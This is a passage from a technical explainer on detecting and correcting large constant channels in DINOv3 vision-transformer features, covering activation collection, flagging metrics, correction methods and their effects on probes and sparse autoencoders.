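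A component can carry information even if the model performs well without it. In the experiment by Ro and colleagues, removing the unstable features improved the probe, but the probe did even better when it had to rely mainly on those features, which suggests that they aren't just noise. Similarly, Parodi and colleagues could read an image's class from individual registers, although the model's performance didn't depend on that information.

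The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the tasks used to test it. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that occur only in DINOv2's registers, and many of these features respond to lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Classification, segmentation and patch matching may not need any of them. Replacing the registers with averages could therefore erase information that a test of image quality or style would detect.

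The registers also show that a network can depend on a component without depending on its image-specific content. Similarly, a probe trained on a perfectly constant channel would recover no information about the image, even if every later block relied on that channel's value.

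## How to detect a constant and correct for it

Nobody appears to have published a list of DINOv3's constant channels, so anyone correcting for them must find them first. Finding them takes one pass over about a thousand images and some averaging. Choosing a correction is harder, because each one also removes or distorts something else.

### Collecting the activations

The measurements need the raw residual stream, because the final normalization shrinks the constants. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reads this stream from the large DINOv3 with forward hooks, small functions that copy each block's output while the model runs. It then averages over the tokens, but finding constants requires keeping the patches, registers and CLS token separate. The Hugging Face library puts the CLS token first, then the registers, then the patches.

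The library can also return hidden states without hooks. Hugging Face's documentation describes both `last_hidden_state` and the last entry of `hidden_states` as coming from the last layer. If the two are identical, both probably include the final normalization, so a hook on the last block is safer.

The documentation's examples load the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds values between 128 and 256 to whole numbers. A channel that varies between 191.7 and 192.3 would look constant because every value would round to 192, so the model should run in 32-bit precision.

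The images should be varied, and all the same size so that positions line up. Adding a mirrored copy of every photograph makes the content symmetric on average, so any remaining difference between left and right comes from the model. About a hundred white-noise images show which values persist without content.

### Flagging channels

For each layer and token type, compute the average μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of every channel c. Two numbers then identify the constant channels:

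- **Constancy:** |μ_c| / σ_c
- **Share of the squared length:** μ_c² / Σ(μ² + σ²), with the sum over all channels

A channel with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has a constancy of 100 but is too small to distort anything. The example channel, with an average of 192 and a standard deviation of 9.6, has a constancy of 20 and a share of 90%. No standard threshold exists, so it makes sense to sort channels by share and look for a gap.

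Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a single number for a whole layer, R = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ and σ are the vectors of the channels' averages and standard deviations. R is 3 for the example token if its large channel is exactly constant. They measured R in 454 combinations of model and layer, including the layers of the 7B DINOv3.

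Differences in length between tokens can make a constant hard to detect. If a channel is 100 in short tokens and 300 in tokens three times as long, it looks variable, although it makes up the same share of each token. Normalizing each token, without learned gains, raised R in the 7B DINOv3 by a median factor of 5.3 and a maximum of 16.9. If R is high only after normalization, subtracting an average from the raw tokens will leave much of the shared signal behind.

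A few extreme tokens can also pull the average away from the typical token. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all tokens, stays reliable even if almost half of them are extreme. In four of 19 models, including the base and 7B versions of DINOv3, extreme tokens made the average vector 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. Simon and colleagues link these tokens to attention sinks and registers, so measuring each token type separately should remove part of the problem.

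### Separating position from image content

One can measure the positional part of a channel by splitting the images into two random halves and averaging the channel at each position within each half. The covariance of the two sets of averages across positions estimates the positional variance. The variance of a single set would overestimate it by including chance variation from the choice of images, which cancels on average in the covariance. The rest of the channel's variance depends on the image.

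Pawlowsky and colleagues instead train a linear regression on about 2.5% of the patches to predict a smooth ramp across the image from either one channel or all channels, then test it on the other patches. The ramps run left to right, top to bottom, diagonally and outward from the centre. Their main test images are 100 micrographs of materials with no preferred direction.

The regression on all channels of the small DINOv2 explained at least 80% of the variation in the ramps. Measuring one layer is not enough, because positional information changes with depth. In a small DINOv3, individual channels became more positional in deeper layers, while in DINOv2 positional information was spread across channels in early layers and decreased later.

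| Result for a channel | Probable explanation |
|---|---|
| Large average, similar in photographs and noise, with little variation | Constant channel |
| Large average in photographs but a very different one in noise | A response that most photographs share |
| Positional variance much larger than the rest | Positional component |
| Average far from the median | A few outlier tokens |

### Tracing a channel to its source

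The blocks that write a constant can be identified from the hidden states alone. A block's average contribution to a channel is the channel's average after the block minus its average before it. If a channel's averages after blocks 10, 20, 30 and 40 are 10, 30, 80 and 192, the last ten blocks supply 112 of the 192, or 58%. For the blocks that contribute most, hooks before and after LayerScale separate the branch's own average from the multiplier γ.

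γ means little without a comparison. If it had nothing to do with the constant, a flagged channel's γ would be among the largest 1% in about one of the 80 branches. Finding it there in 40 branches would be good evidence of a link, as with the matching peaks that Gan and colleagues found in diffusion transformers. Since γ can trade off against the weights before it, a fairer comparison multiplies each channel's γ by the length of its row in the branch's output matrix.

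### What each correction does

The table shows the effect of the main corrections on the example channel. All values are relative to the standard deviation of an ordinary channel after the same correction.

| Correction | Average | Standard deviation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 9.6 | The channel dominates most comparisons |
| Final layer normalization, with a gain of 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.01 | Useful variation nearly disappears, and the gains fit only the last layer |
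| Mean subtraction | 0 | 9.6 | A fluctuating channel still dominates |
| Per-channel standardization | 0 | 1 | Noise grows in channels that hardly vary |
| Batch normalization, before its learned gain and offset | 0 | 1 | The same, and results depend on the batch in training mode |
| Principal component analysis with whitening | 0 | 1 | Noise grows in weak directions, and single channels lose their identity |
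| Deletion | 0 | 0 | Any signal in the channel is lost |

The final normalization reduces the channel's variation far more than its average. When the channel rises by 5%, the token's standard deviation rises by about 4.5%. The normalized value therefore rises by only about 0.5%, and multiplying by the channel's tiny gain makes the absolute change smaller still. Most of the fluctuation instead changes the size of all the other channels.

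Whitening rotates the features onto their principal components and scales each component to a variance of 1. It is the only correction in the table that also removes correlations between channels. It needs far more data than the others because it has to estimate how every pair of channels varies together.

### The advice for DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the model's final layer normalization to final-layer features. They also suggest batch normalization as an alternative, since the large values are consistent across patches and images. For earlier layers, they found that the final normalization's learned parameters hurt some tasks, where batch normalization or principal component analysis worked well instead.

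Their own segmentation and depth systems apply the final layer normalization to features from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and then add a learned batch normalization. Although this seems to go against the warning, the poorly fitting parameters hardly matter, because batch normalization subtracts each channel's average, which cancels any fixed offset, and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which cancels any fixed gain. The remaining effect of the layer normalization is to rescale each token.

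Hugging Face's backbone class, which passes feature maps to other programs, has its `apply_layernorm` option on by default. For earlier layers, it is best to turn the option off or add batch normalization afterwards.

The final normalization also adds a constant, its learned offset, to every token. When computing cosine similarity, it is therefore worth subtracting the average patch after the normalization as well.

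Combining features from several layers requires a common scale. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) uses layers 16, 20 and 24 of the large DINOv3 to detect defects in industrial products. For each layer, the method fits principal components to normal patches and measures how far a new patch lies from the subspace those components span. Dividing each layer's squared distance by that layer's typical noise variance raised the area under the ROC curve for defect detection by 0.65 to 2.81 points compared with adding the raw distances.

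### Averages from the wrong images

Suppose the large channel averages 192 in photographs but 170 in X-rays. Subtracting the photographs' average from X-ray features leaves an offset of −22 in that channel in every patch, which is enough to give unrelated patches a cosine similarity of about 0.11. Subtracting an average computed on X-rays instead removes the offset.

Subtracting a separate average from each of two datasets would hide a real difference between them. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026), which trains an image generator, compares features of real and generated images. It estimates the averages and standard deviations on real images only and applies them to both sets, so the differences remain visible. When evaluating a model on new images, the statistics should likewise come from the training set. Siméoni and colleagues do this for artwork recognition by fitting the whitening to the training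 images.

### Scales that inflate noise

Standardization multiplies a channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, even if its variation is only rounding error. *Sphere Encoder 2* prevents this in one of its feature extractors by never dividing by less than a tenth of the median standard deviation. If the median is 1, the channel is multiplied by only 10, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.1. This limit also prevents division by zero when a channel is perfectly constant.

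Scales estimated from too few patches can be much worse. Pröll and Hegenbart normally use one noise variance per layer, pooled over 128 groups of similar patches. When they estimated a separate variance for each group from a single reference image, detection scores fell by up to 30 points and defect localization scores by up to 81.

Standardization can also reverse a scientific conclusion. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) measures how closely the similarities between images in a neural network match those in the brain. With raw features, an untrained network matched the visual area V1 better than a trained one, by 0.030 in correlation. With each channel standardized, the trained network matched better, by 0.011.

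Across 60 combinations of network and image resolution, raw and standardized results tended to differ more where the averages made up more of the features' squared length (rank correlation 0.68). Neither version is automatically right, because standardization gives weak channels as much influence as strong ones. Reporting both shows whether a conclusion depends on standardization.

### Corrections inside the network

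These corrections should be applied to a copy of the features. Subtracting 192 from the stream in the middle of the network would rescale the other channels, so every later block would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. That would be an ablation, which can't show what the original features contained.

Anyone who edits corrected features has to undo the correction before putting them back into the network. If v is the edited vector, μ the average and s the vector of standard deviations, the network should receive μ + s ⊙ v. Otherwise the edit also removes the constant, and the change in the output combines the effects of the edit and the removal.

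A causal test should also change only one thing at a time. *How are linear representations learned?* removes the nonlinearity from one block's MLP, measures that block's output, and restores the MLP before testing the next block. For a constant channel, the natural first intervention is to replace its values with their mean.

### Choosing a correction

For similarity maps of final-layer features, a good default is to apply the final normalization and then subtract the mean. For earlier layers, subtracting the average patch is enough if the large channels barely vary, and standardization is better if they do vary. After the correction, the average cosine similarity between patches of unrelated images should be close to zero.

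Matching between images may also require the noise-image projection. Alasmawi and colleagues compute its directions once and reuse them for every dataset. The procedure comes from *INSID3* (2026), a segmentation method that uses the projected features only to match patches between images. It uses the original features to group patches within an image, where information about position helps.

For probes, standardizing the features using training-set statistics and a lower limit on the standard deviation works well. A trained batch normalization layer has much the same effect. Deleting the channel is the worst choice.

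For sparse autoencoders, the best-tested correction is to set the initial bias to the geometric median of the input tokens. Simon and colleagues studied dead features, which do not activate on any of 100,000 test tokens. Before training, a feature with encoder weights w receives w·μ + w·(x − μ) from a token x, where μ is the average token. If μ is large, w·μ determines which features activate, regardless of the image.

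For an autoencoder with 8,192 features, of which it keeps the 64 strongest per token, they predict that the share of dead features at the start is about

Φ(2.42 − 4.26/R)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The example token, with R = 3, gives 84%. They measured these shares in DINOv3:

| Model and layer | No centring (%) | Ordinary average (%) | Geometric median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
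| Base, layer 3 | 57.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| 7B, layer 4 | 87.6 | 59.0 | 2.3 |

If the formula holds for layer 4 of the 7B model, R is about 3.4, so the average would account for about 92% of the squared length of the normalized tokens. This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show how many channels share that average. Simon and colleagues chose these layers because the two kinds of centring differed most in them.

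Training doesn't reliably correct a poorly initialized bias. In three other models with large averages, the bias accounted for less than 0.3% of the average after 100,000 steps. Normalizing each token doesn't replace centring. In a protein model, normalization cut dead features from about 75% to 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer known biological concepts than one without any correction.

Centring still leaves some features dead at the start in the first two layers of the 7B DINOv3, where a few directions hold most of the variance. Whitening removed these dead features. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective number of directions, measured after normalizing each token, is below about 2% of the number of channels (roughly 80 in the 7B model).
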